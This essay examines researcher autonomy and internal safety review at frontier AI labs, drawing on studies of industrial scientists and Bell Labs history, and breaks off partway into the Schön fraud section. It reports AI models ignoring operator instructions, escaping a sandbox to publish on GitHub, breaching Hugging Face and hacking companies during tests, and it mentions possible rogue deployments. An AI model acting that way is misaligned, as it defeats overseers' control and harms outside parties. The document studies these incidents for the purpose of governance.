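# Researcher autonomy and internal safety review in frontier AI labs

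## What researcher autonomy and safety review mean in an AI lab

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They employ scientists who expect a say in what they study and how. Researchers who study industrial laboratories call this freedom autonomy. The labs also run internal safety reviews, in which people inside the company check whether a project may start, continue, be used internally or be published.

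Researcher autonomy and safety review both affect ordinary decisions, such as whether a training experiment can start. For example, a researcher may want to reward a model for completing long programming tasks, letting it write and run its own code while it learns. She expects the experiment to produce a much more capable model. She also knows that a model trained this way may look for shortcuts, including ways out of the sandbox, the closed computing environment that should keep it away from other systems. Nobody outside the company will use the model during the experiment, and perhaps nobody ever will. The decision on whether the run can begin, and on what conditions, could rest with the researcher alone, her manager, a safety team or the company's executives.

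### How harm can arise before release

A safety check before release is not enough for powerful AI, according to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Such a check is enough for most products because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives three reasons why powerful AI is different. Someone may steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Employees may misuse a model that only they can reach. The model may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, possibly during training. METR adds that withdrawing a model from the public ends the danger from outside users, but the model remains worth stealing for as long as the company stores it.

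A model can be dangerous while it is still being trained. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when a grader accepts the result. To learn programming, it has to run programs, often with access to tools and networks, so it acts on real computers before it is finished. If it earns the reward by a forbidden method, training can make it more likely to use that method again.

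Testing carries a similar risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted its work on GitHub. Staff closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it in their own entries. The damage was slight, though OpenAI had no way to make the research result private again.

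More serious cases followed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organization Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

Internal deployment, the stage between testing and release, is a company's use of an AI model it built, whether or not the public also has access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. The paper distinguishes these systems by three features: they may run with fewer safeguards than public versions, a few employees or other AI systems have privileged access to them, and the company can put them to its most valuable use, research on the next generation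 of AI. Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep a growing number of systems internal, some for their entire working life.

That was a forecast in 2025. By November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. A check that takes place only before release would not cover a model that the company never releases.

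Labs have used weaker safeguards on models running internally than on public versions. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic's Claude models also ran without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. A lab can have a sound reason for this, since testing how well a model can hack requires a model that does not refuse, but having a good reason does not make the model any better contained. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found more broadly that agents in internal use at AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

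Testing models before release is still useful. METR called it likely necessary, because it can prevent many harms by outside users, but insufficient on its own.

### Strategic and operational autonomy

Strategic autonomy is a researcher's freedom to choose which problem to work on. Operational autonomy is the freedom to choose how to work on a problem once it is set. The distinction goes back to Lotte Bailyn's 1985 article on autonomy in industrial R&D laboratories.

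The researcher in the example exercises strategic autonomy when she decides to study long programming tasks rather than, say, speech recognition. If her manager had assigned the topic and let her choose the training method and model size, she would have only operational autonomy. The reverse can also occur, when a scientist chooses her own topic but has to use prescribed software, machines and procedures.

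Safety rules can affect one of these freedoms more than the other. In August 2026 OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This kind of rule restricts how researchers work but not which problems they choose, while a ban on a topic does the opposite. Some measures are harder to classify. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it continued smaller runs to test its safeguards. Researchers in that position can still work on their problem, but they temporarily lose the most direct way to do so.

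The difference matters because scientists may not value the two freedoms equally. *Project Selection Models or Professional Autonomy?* (1999), an article on corporate laboratories in high-technology industries, noted that earlier scholarship emphasized autonomy in selecting projects as central to industrial scientists. If that holds in AI, a rule about sandboxes should reduce researchers' goodwill toward a lab less than a rule about topics.

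### Where review can take place

A company can review the example project at five points. The first is the choice of project, when the researcher has an idea and perhaps a budget request. The second is the start of the experiment, when she has a concrete plan with a model, a set of tasks and a list of tools. The third is the decision on internal deployment, since colleagues will want to use the model if the run succeeds. The fourth, if the researcher wants to publish her method, is publication review, a check of the paper before she may submit it. The fifth is release to the public.

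Reviewing a project when it is chosen lets a lab stop it before spending much money, but reviewers have almost nothing to go on except a description. By the time of release, they can examine a finished model, but the company has already spent its money and any harm from training has already happened.

A model changes as it trains, so reviewers who approve a long run on its first day are judging a model that will be more capable when the run ends. This is presumably why OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, addresses continuing runs as well as starting them. It calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe, though it described that standard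 as an aspiration.

Companies do not necessarily cover all five points, or commit firmly to the ones they do cover. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment, and does not treat project choice or publication as separate stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development, so early review is allowed but not guaranteed.

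### Six features of a review system

Two companies may both review experiments at the start and still have very different review systems. Six features are enough to describe any review system, whether the reviewers are a university's biosafety committee, a local body that checks genetic engineering research, or the executives of an AI lab. The right-hand column below uses these features to describe the monitoring rule for training runs and evaluations that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

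| Feature | Question | OpenAI's monitoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What brings a project to the reviewers? | Reinforcement learning or an evaluation in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol uses tools |
| Timing | Does review come before, during or after the work? | During the work; OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up a concern |
| Reviewers | Who judges? | Automated monitors first; for the gravest alerts, the safety, security and research teams |
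| Power | What can the reviewers do? | OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Appeal | How can a researcher contest the decision? | The announcement describes no separate route |
| Record | What remains in writing, and who can read it? | Security logs, whose collection OpenAI was still improving |

Much of the friction between researchers and reviewers comes from waiting. Prior approval means that work may not begin until reviewers agree. Registration lets researchers start once they have notified reviewers, and the review follows. It suits projects that can do little damage in their first days. It would be risky for the training run in the example, because a model can find a hole in its sandbox within an hour.

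How much a researcher needs a way to appeal depends on how much power reviewers have. She hardly needs one if they can only advise, because she can carry on regardless, but if a single reviewer holds a veto and no one hears objections, one misjudgment can end a project. The record also matters, because without it nobody can find out later how often the reviewers were wrong.

### False stops and missed hazards

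Safety review can fail in two ways. A false stop occurs when a review blocks or delays a safe project. A missed hazard is a dangerous project that passes review or never reaches it.

When reviewers' time is fixed, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a lab receives 100 proposals a month, of which 5 are dangerous, and its reviewers have 200 hours. A thorough review takes 10 hours, so they can complete 20. If the other 80 projects go ahead unexamined, every dangerous one among them is a missed hazard. If the 80 have to wait, the lab makes at least 75 false stops, because at most 5 of them are dangerous. Triage, a quick first sorting that decides which projects need full review, helps reviewers choose the right 20. But triage is itself a review, with very little time for each project, and it also produces errors.

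The reviewers could instead spend two hours on every proposal. If they then judged four in five dangerous projects and four in five safe ones correctly, they would catch 4 of the 5 dangerous projects and stop 19 of the 95 safe ones. Researchers would experience review mostly as obstruction, and they would be right about 19 of the 23 stops, even though the reviewers had caught most of the dangerous projects. A stricter standard might catch the fifth dangerous project, but it would also stop more safe ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the lab would need more review time or better evidence from each hour of review.

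How strict the standard should be depends on how harmful a missed hazard is compared with a false stop. Let *p* be the probability that a project is dangerous, *M* the harm from a missed hazard and *F* the harm from a false stop. Letting the project run has an expected harm of *pM*, and stopping it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Stopping therefore does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed hazard is 99 times as harmful as a false stop, reviewers should stop any project with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. Two people who agree about the risk of an experiment can still disagree about whether to allow it, because they may weigh these harms differently.

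OpenAI's account of its long-running model gives examples of both errors. Tests before internal deployment missed the unwanted behavior, and the company paused access once staff saw it. The first version of the new safeguards was "deliberately conservative", and OpenAI kept tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The 30-minute rule of August favors stopping in doubtful cases.

Automated monitors can help reviewers cover more work in the same time, but they need extra computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use. Outside testers have been getting less time. Some told Axios that they had days instead of weeks to study a model before release, often through a single connection shared with other testers, with a limit on queries.

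### What each side fears

Researchers and their employers feel the effects of false stops directly. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, on top of a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Safety and alignment work also had to move to the more secure environments, although OpenAI put it first in the queue. Other effects are harder to see. A stopped experiment produces no result, so nobody learns whether the idea was good. A scientist who is refused repeatedly can leave for a competitor, where the same experiment may go ahead under looser rules, and the first lab then loses the scientist without making anyone safer.

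The opposite worry is that the people who decide don't bear the risk. A successful experiment gives the researcher a result and a reputation and gives her company a better model, but if the model escapes or is stolen, much of the damage falls on outsiders. METR objected that labs which develop models in secret expose the public to danger without its knowledge or consent. It pointed out that society already demands strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. In the formula, a lab that counts only its own losses will set *M* too low and approve too much.

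Staff, however, sometimes want stricter control over the work than their managers do. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Employees who spoke to Mills likewise feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

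## What studies of industrial scientists found about autonomy

The harm done when a safety review wrongly stops a project depends on what scientists achieve without interference and how much they mind it. Social scientists have studied both questions since at least the 1960s. They have learned more about which freedoms scientists want than about how those freedoms affect their work, partly because employers tend to give the most freedom to people who were already doing well.

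### Freedom over goals and freedom over methods

Industrial scientists may care less about choosing their own problems than their employers assume. *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab* (Bailyn, 1984) drew on four years of research in corporate laboratories in the United States and Britain. Bailyn interviewed 16 professionals at length in one laboratory and judged that only two wanted the autonomy of an academic, who chooses problems and publishes freely. In another laboratory, three of 14 did. Many of the others wanted managers to tell them what the company needed. They resented having no say in how the work was done, for example in hiring technicians, and having to collect signatures along the way. One said that "these approval processes destroy initiative".

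Bailyn thought that laboratories controlled how scientists worked when they should have controlled what they worked on, and she traced the mistake to recruitment. Recruiters competed for the best graduates of the top universities and promised them more exploratory work than the company wanted. Managers then avoided giving the newcomers clear assignments because they believed scientists work best when left alone. But the managers still had to deliver results the business could use, so they tried to steer the work through authorizations and sign-offs. This left scientists with strategic autonomy (the freedom to choose problems) but little operational autonomy (the freedom to decide how to work on them). A scientist could do "a perfect job and still be a flop", as one of them had discovered, and might learn only at her annual review that she had picked a problem the company did not value.

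To test her idea, Bailyn asked 18 professionals in a consumer products company's central laboratory to place themselves on scales from 1 to 9 for each kind of autonomy. She had performance evaluations for ten of them.

| Group | Strategic, at start of career | Operational, at start of career | Strategic, now | Operational, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five top performers | 3.1 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
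| Five average performers | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

By the time Bailyn met them, the top performers had more freedom both to choose goals and to decide how to pursue them, but they remembered starting with much less say over goals. She concluded that a scientist should begin with a well-defined problem and freedom over how to solve it, and gain influence over goals with experience. Ten people's memories are weak evidence, and she called her data "suggestive at best". The top performers' freedom in mid-career may also have been their managers' reward for good work rather than a cause of it.

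If Bailyn is right, a sign-off before every training run could cause more resentment than a ban on a few topics. The older view that industrial scientists care most about choosing their projects implies the opposite. But her interviewees were complaining about controls that served budgets and business goals. A scientist who is annoyed at needing a signature to hire a technician may accept one for an experiment that could break out of its sandbox, and some OpenAI employees asked for more monitoring than their executives wanted. Bailyn also defined operational autonomy as freedom within given resource limits. A lab could treat its sandbox rules as such a limit, if researchers know them before planning an experiment.

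### Freedom and coordination

Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews surveyed about 1,300 scientists and engineers in 11 organizations for their book *Scientists in Organizations* (1966). They compared people's working conditions with their performance, which they measured partly by colleagues' judgments and partly by counts of papers, patents and reports. The effective scientists valued freedom and pursued their own ideas, but they also had a lot of contact with colleagues. Autonomy went with good performance in moderately coordinated departments, but the most autonomous people in the most loosely coordinated departments did poorly, apparently because little in their surroundings challenged them.

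A survey of this kind cannot show whether scientists ran out of ideas because they were isolated or became isolated after running out of ideas. Still, the result is evidence against the belief that any outside influence on a scientist's work makes it worse. Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, became the best-known attempt to combine freedom with a common purpose.

A much smaller field study, *Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs*, covered 32 scientists who each ran a one-person project. Scientists doing development work were more satisfied and got along better with others if they had high autonomy than if they had low autonomy. The study found no such difference among those doing research, but with 32 people split into four groups, it could have detected only a large one.

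Managers give researchers more autonomy on some projects than on others. In *Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development*, Gambardella, Khashabi and Panico (2020) studied individual projects to see when managers delegate decisions to researchers. They considered two reasons to delegate: researchers can make more competent decisions about a specific problem, and having control makes them work harder. They argued that one reason gets stronger and the other weaker as a project gains "project-relevant capital", the resources that make researchers more productive on it. In their data, researchers had the most autonomy where such capital was scarce or plentiful, and the least in between. They took this as suggestive evidence that both reasons play a part.

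In an AI lab, the most important resource of this kind is probably computing power. If the same curve held there, researchers would have a lot of freedom on the largest experiments, which are also the most likely to produce a dangerous model, and the lab could not count on ordinary management to supervise those experiments closely. This is an extrapolation from other industries, and the curve describes what managers chose, which may not have been best for the projects. The point about competence applies more directly, because the person who designed an experiment usually knows the most about what it might do. Safety reviewers depend on researchers to tell them this, and they will learn less from those who see them as an obstacle.

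### What scientists pay for the freedom to publish

Salaries are another way to measure how much scientists value a freedom. If scientists like to publish, a company that lets them should be able to hire them for less. Comparing salaries across scientists can hide this effect, because the best scientists can get both high pay and permission to publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person.

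Stern's subjects were biologists looking for long-term jobs after their first postdoctoral position. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Williams 2015). Stern recorded whether each employer allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether researchers could continue their postdoctoral projects. Across the whole sample, he did not find the expected lower pay for scientific freedom. When he compared offers made to the same person, the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out academic jobs.

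The lower pay does not mean that publishing is merely a perk. It may also make a company's researchers more productive, and the company may share the gain with them. In the model on Williams's slides, a scientist's wage is

*w* = *γβ* + *γ*(*φb* − *a*)*S*

where *γ* is her ability, *β* is the output per unit of ability without scientific freedom, and *S* is 1 if the company allows that freedom and 0 if it does not. The productivity gain from freedom is *b*, the scientist's share of the gain is *φ*, and the value she places on the freedom is *a*. Pay falls whenever *a* is greater than *φb*. Suppose that a scientist values publishing at $20,000 a year, and that her publishing is worth $30,000 to the company, which passes on a third. She would earn $10,000 less than in a job without publishing. The discount is only half of what publishing is worth to her, and the company gains as well.

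Stern had to assume that all the offers were equally serious, and that jobs with more scientific freedom did not differ in other ways that affected pay. The sample is also small. A young biologist may also accept a lower salary as an investment, because publications will help her get a better job later.

The average also hides wide differences between people. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing without extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to advance their careers wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge, and abler and better-trained scientists wanted more. People may choose differently in a survey than they would with a real job, but the pattern suggests that a lab that banned publishing would have to raise pay most for its strongest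 candidates. It would probably also end up with more people who do not mind secrecy. A publication review that delays a paper by two weeks is much less restrictive than a ban, and these studies did not estimate how much compensation scientists would want for a delay.

The same taste for freedom may explain why companies direct some research closely and leave other research alone. Williams presents a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which a scientist who controls her own work accepts a basic wage *R*. A company that wants to direct her must pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*, where *α* is the probability that she would have preferred the commercially practical approach anyway and *z* is how much she dislikes working on an approach she did not prefer. Whether the company gains enough from directing her to justify the higher wage depends on how close the research is to a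 product.

Williams's example is a drug worth $10 billion that must pass through ten stages of research. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, an idea entering the last stage has an expected value of $5 billion, so the extra pay scientists require to accept direction hardly matters. An idea entering the first stage is worth less than $10 million, so it can make sense to save on wages and let scientists follow their interests. The model therefore supports giving scientists freedom early in a line of research and directing their work later. But it includes only commercial value, and an AI experiment can be dangerous long before anyone expects to sell the result. A lab that followed the model alone would leave some hazardous work unsupervised.

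### Funding that tolerates failure

Some of the strongest evidence that freedom changes what scientists produce comes from universities. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, typically funded a defined project for three to five years and was unforgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, funded people instead of projects, usually for an initial five years. Its scientists could abandon a failing idea without asking permission, and those who lost their appointment were still funded for two more years.

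In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. He put most of his effort into it anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. If the reviewers had been able to forbid the project, they would have stopped one of the most valuable experiments in their field without learning that they had been wrong.

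Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories. They dropped people who had no good counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier successes and funding most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed.

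HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The advantage took four or five years to appear. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. The 35 percent figure comes from a simpler comparison between the groups, which did not check how each scientist's output had changed.

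HHMI did review its scientists, though leniently at first. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments after the first term and about 28 percent of the remaining ones after the second. A scientist's achievements made a clear difference only at the second review. NIH's reviewers gave HHMI scientists' grant applications worse scores than the prize winners' applications. Azoulay and colleagues saw this as a sign that NIH's review discourages exploration, but acknowledged that scientists with secure funding may simply have put less effort into their applications.

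HHMI's selection panel may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Universities had to nominate candidates, who could not apply themselves. This makes it less likely that adventurous scientists selected themselves, but the panel still chose among the nominees. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. Their freedom came with longer funding and better feedback, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from freedom alone.

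### What carries over to AI labs

In all of these studies, the worst outcome of a bad project is wasted time and money, and none of them counted accidents. HHMI tolerated failure by accepting that some ideas would not work, and an AI lab can do the same without accepting that a model might escape its sandbox. NIH's reviewers judged whether a project was likely to succeed, and Capecchi's case shows how badly such a judgment can go wrong. Safety reviewers do not need to judge whether an experiment is promising, and if they start rejecting experiments on that basis, they will make the errors of scientific review as well as those of safety review.

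The studies can help a lab estimate *F*, the harm of a false stop, but they don't cover *p*, the probability that a project is dangerous, or *M*, the harm if reviewers miss a dangerous one. Better estimates of *F* may also change the decision less than expected. If freedom turned out to be twice as valuable as reviewers thought, a 1 percent threshold for stopping a project would rise to only about 2 percent. Estimates of the harm an escaped or stolen model could do differ by far more than a factor of two.

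Studies can easily overstate the value of freedom, because freer scientists may have been better to begin with. Stern, for example, found the pay discount only when he compared offers to the same person. Pelz and Andrews, like Bailyn, compared different people at one time, so they could not correct for such differences in this way. Azoulay and colleagues did better by correcting for the differences they could observe, but they studied elite academics.

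The restrictions also differ in size. NIH and HHMI offered different conditions for years at a time, and these affected everything a scientist did. A safety check that takes two days and applies to one experiment in twenty would leave most of a researcher's freedom intact, so the loss should be much smaller than the gap between the two groups of biologists. The loss could grow if reviews were slow or unpredictable enough that researchers stopped proposing unusual experiments. Since the most-cited papers accounted for the largest gains at HHMI, even a few abandoned ideas could be a serious loss, and a lab that counts only formally rejected projects would not notice them.

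## Bell Labs and freedom within a company mission

Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) did research and development for AT&T, which held a near-monopoly on American telephone service. AT&T and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, owned the laboratory jointly from 1925 until the breakup of AT&T in 1984. Scientists at Bell Labs invented the transistor, founded information theory and discovered radio waves from space. Managers had more control over the choice of research than admirers often suggest when they credit these successes to unlimited freedom. Managers exercised this control mainly through hiring and yearly reviews, and seldom by approving projects one at a time.

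### A small research department with secure funding

Most of the Bell Labs staff developed telephone equipment. Noll (2015), who was an engineer there in the 1960s, wrote in *Memories* that the research department had about 6 percent of the staff and that research took about 12 percent of the budget. In 1965, when Bell Labs had over 14,000 employees, that would have meant roughly 850 people in research. Their work cost AT&T about 0.3 percent of its revenue.

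As a regulated monopoly, AT&T could fund Bell Labs by adding what MIT Technology Review called a "research tax" to every call and sale. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, by the historian Riordan (2010), argued that this steady income let managers support work that might not pay off for decades, if ever. After 1984 AT&T had to compete, and in 1990 its head of research, Arno Penzias, reorganized Bell Labs around nearer-term business needs. Many senior scientists left. Frontier AI labs compete with one another for customers, so they could adopt Bell Labs' management methods and still lack the patience those methods depended on.

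### Who decided what to study

In its early years Bell Labs had no policy of letting scientists choose their research. Clinton Davisson, a staff physicist, was assigned work that grew out of a patent dispute over vacuum tubes. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, he had to persuade managers to let him study whether electrons behave like waves. His 1927 experiment showed that they do and won him a Nobel Prize ten years later. The prize also made Bell Labs more attractive to William Shockley, who later led the transistor group.

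Karl Jansky had less freedom. While looking for the sources of static in transatlantic radio calls, he found in 1932 that some of it came from interstellar space. Managers barred him from studying it further because astronomy lay outside the company's business. That reason was defensible, but the decision kept him from working in radio astronomy, the field his discovery had started.

Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936 and was president from 1951 to 1959, gave selected scientists more freedom. In 1938 he let a small group that included Shockley choose its own problems within the physics of semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity only under some conditions. He warned his superiors in 1940 that such work would bring no immediate results. Kelly also kept researchers out of product development because he thought it would make them lose touch with their fields. After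 Shockley's group made the first transistor, Kelly assigned another manager to turn it into a product. Shockley went on to design a better type, the junction transistor.

By about 1960, Bell Labs managers rarely told researchers what to work on. The economist Nelson (1962) found in *The Link Between Science and Invention* that they steered research by deciding which kinds of scientist to hire. Bell Labs employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, so its staff seldom wanted to start projects unrelated to communications. A scientist who became interested in a new field could explore it for a while, since trying it was the best way to find out whether it was promising. If the work stayed irrelevant to communications, managers would eventually ask him to "return to the fold, or leave". They had no agreed limit on how long to wait, but they gave young scientists less time than senior ones.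 This is close to Bailyn's later recommendation that scientists get more say over goals as they gain experience.

Nelson thought the system worked because a scientist usually knows better than the research director how promising a project is, but often cannot yet explain why. Researchers also had to be able to drop their work and help one another as results came in, and an executive who had to approve each change could not have kept up. Bell Labs did not pay especially well for industry, yet it recruited scientists who would not have worked at any other company. This fits the evidence that scientists accept lower pay for scientific freedom.

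According to Noll, a researcher only had to convince a department head to start a project, with no long proposal or panel of reviewers. Stricter checks came later. Every year, department heads ranked their scientists against one another, and the ranking affected their pay. Managers could reassign people who produced nothing, and they closed whole lines of work, including a study of intelligence in pigeons. William Baker, who ran research from 1955 to 1973, became upset when people said his scientists had been free to do anything. He said managers chose the areas of research but in a way that left scientists feeling free.

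Research managers also protected their staff from the parent company. AT&T objected to work on computer music and art, and Baker and his colleague John Pierce defended it. In 1965, a New York gallery exhibited computer-generated pictures by Noll and another researcher despite AT&T's objections, though Bell Labs had to limit the publicity. Bell Labs researchers therefore had an informal way to appeal AT&T's objections, but it depended on having a boss with enough standing to argue with headquarters.

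### The freedom to say no

The development departments could easily have filled the small research department's time with urgent problems. Ralph Bown, Baker's predecessor as head of research, addressed this risk in a 1952 talk on keeping a research organization vital. He defended researchers' "freedom to say no" to any person or group that brought them a problem. He also wanted researchers to be free to publish, and he distrusted laboratories that depended on a dominant director.

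Gilliam's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* gives almost the opposite account, in which the one firm rule was that researchers could not refuse a request for help from engineers or other researchers. Bown was running the department when he spoke, so he is the better witness to its policy in the early 1950s. The two accounts may also describe different kinds of requests. A physicist could spend an afternoon on an engineer's question without making it her own research project, and Noll remembered researchers as readily available for this kind of advice. An AI lab could similarly let researchers decline safety projects but require them to answer safety reviewers' questions about their own experiments.

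Gilliam describes the system as a "long leash" within a "narrow fence", meaning that scientists could explore freely as long as their work mattered to the telephone business. They learned what mattered from regular contact with engineers and factories. Systems engineers, about a tenth of Bell Labs' staff, studied both the telephone network and the latest research and looked for ways to connect them. When Pierce was new, for example, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and then left him alone, which he later called "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He found useful problems by talking to colleagues who needed better tubes.

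Other writers emphasize freedom far more. 1517's *Why Bell Labs Worked* attributes the laboratory's success to "radical freedom and autonomy", including the freedom to waste time and resources. Begley, in *Inside Bell Labs*, describes one scientist who studied ants in Brazil and another, Anthony Tyson, who observed distant galaxies. Such people were not typical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, rode a unicycle down the corridors and became a symbol of the laboratory's freedom, but he wrote to his supervisor that this freedom had always seemed to him "something of a special favor". Tyson also worked on applied projects, and his image-processing software was used for fingerprint detection.

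Gilliam's reading fits the evidence from Nelson, Noll and Baker better, provided that managers could move the fence, setting it wide for scientists who had proved themselves and narrow for everyone else. However, much of this evidence comes from successful researchers and their bosses. One scientist recalled that "the humble Ph.D.'s" felt "like cogs in a very large machine". The effect of the management system also cannot be separated from the effects of monopoly revenue and exceptional recruits.

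### The transistor as a sensitive project

In 1945 Kelly and Shockley began bringing together physicists, chemists and metallurgists to study solid materials. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors. In its early reports, the group described its purpose as advancing knowledge of semiconductors and did not mention amplifiers, although Shockley hoped to build one.

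Shockley's first design used an electric field from outside a semiconductor to control the current inside it. The effect was at best about a thousandth of what he had calculated. John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. He and Walter Brattain tested this idea. In one experiment, they placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal and saw that connecting a battery to the first contact increased the current through the second. By the end of December 1947 they had an amplifier based on a principle nobody had planned to use.

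If Bell Labs had screened projects for sensitivity in 1945, reviewers would have found a general study of semiconductors with a long list of possible uses. The project became sensitive more than two years after it began, because of an unexpected result. Approval at the start cannot deal with such a change, so a lab also needs a rule that sends a project back to reviewers when its results differ from the plan.

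Bell Labs kept the transistor secret until June 1948 while it prepared patents. Physicists at Purdue University had studied germanium during the war and had already observed some of the effects behind the transistor. Brinkman (2003), in *Integrity in Industrial Research*, recalled that the inventors, Bardeen and Brattain, feared Purdue would announce the discovery first. Purdue did not, and its scientists later explained that they had not been thinking about devices. The six months of secrecy put the inventors' credit at risk but did not stop their research. Bell Labs also briefed the military before the public announcement, which gave officers a chance to raise concerns while the invention was still secret.

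The laboratory's ordinary publication rules served the same commercial purpose. Noll recalled that in the 1960s, every paper or talk for an outside audience needed advance approval. Colleagues commented on the draft, and a release form then went to senior managers in the areas concerned and to the patent department, partly so that nobody disclosed a patentable idea too early. This process was a forerunner of the publication review that AI companies use today. Bell Labs had much more formal controls on publishing research than on starting it. Noll recalled that colleagues' criticism improved the papers, and he did not find the process burdensome. He saw nothing like it later as a university professor. Researchers may tolerate compulsory review more readily if it also helps their work.

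After the announcement, the technology spread widely, partly because the government insisted on it. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge and new ones at reasonable rates. Texas Instruments, one of the two companies that invented the integrated circuit, used this access. The other, Fairchild Semiconductor, was founded by former colleagues of Shockley, who had himself left Bell Labs in 1955.

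Patents let Bell Labs publish a discovery without giving up its right to profit from it, so secrecy was necessary only until the lawyers had finished the patent work. Patents don't remove the need for secrecy when the knowledge itself is dangerous. An AI lab that patented a hazardous training method could sue anyone who copied it, but the patent would also make the method public.

### Physical danger

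Bell Labs had a safety department, which helped design and monitor laboratories that used poisonous materials or high voltage. Corridors in the chemistry areas had emergency showers. These measures protected people in the building from known hazards. Noll does not say that the safety department decided whether research could go ahead, and he mentions only the research department head when he describes how projects started.

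Larry Kersta, a Bell Labs researcher, built a business on "voiceprints", pictures of speech that he offered as a way to identify speakers in criminal investigations. Voiceprints are not unique in the way fingerprints are, so they could have helped convict innocent people. Other Bell Labs researchers testified against voiceprints in court. Their expertise was valuable, but the method was already in use by the time they corrected the mistake.

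The history of Bell Labs is mostly about relevance, secrecy and scientific honesty, and much less about physical danger. It is good evidence that a company can direct scientists without approving every project, and that scientists will accept checks on what they publish. But we can't infer much from it about whether the same light control would catch a dangerous experiment, because managers could safely wait years to see how an irrelevant idea turned out, and they couldn't do that with a hazardous one.

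### The Schön fraud

The best-documented failure of internal checking at Bell Labs came after the breakup, when the laboratory belonged to Lucent Technologies, an AT&T spin-off. Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist, had reported a series of spectacular results, including a single-molecule transistor and the first plastic superconductor. In May 2002 managers appointed a five-member committee, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, to investigate claims that he had falsified data. Three members came from universities, one from Bell Labs and one from Agere Systems, a Lucent spin-off.

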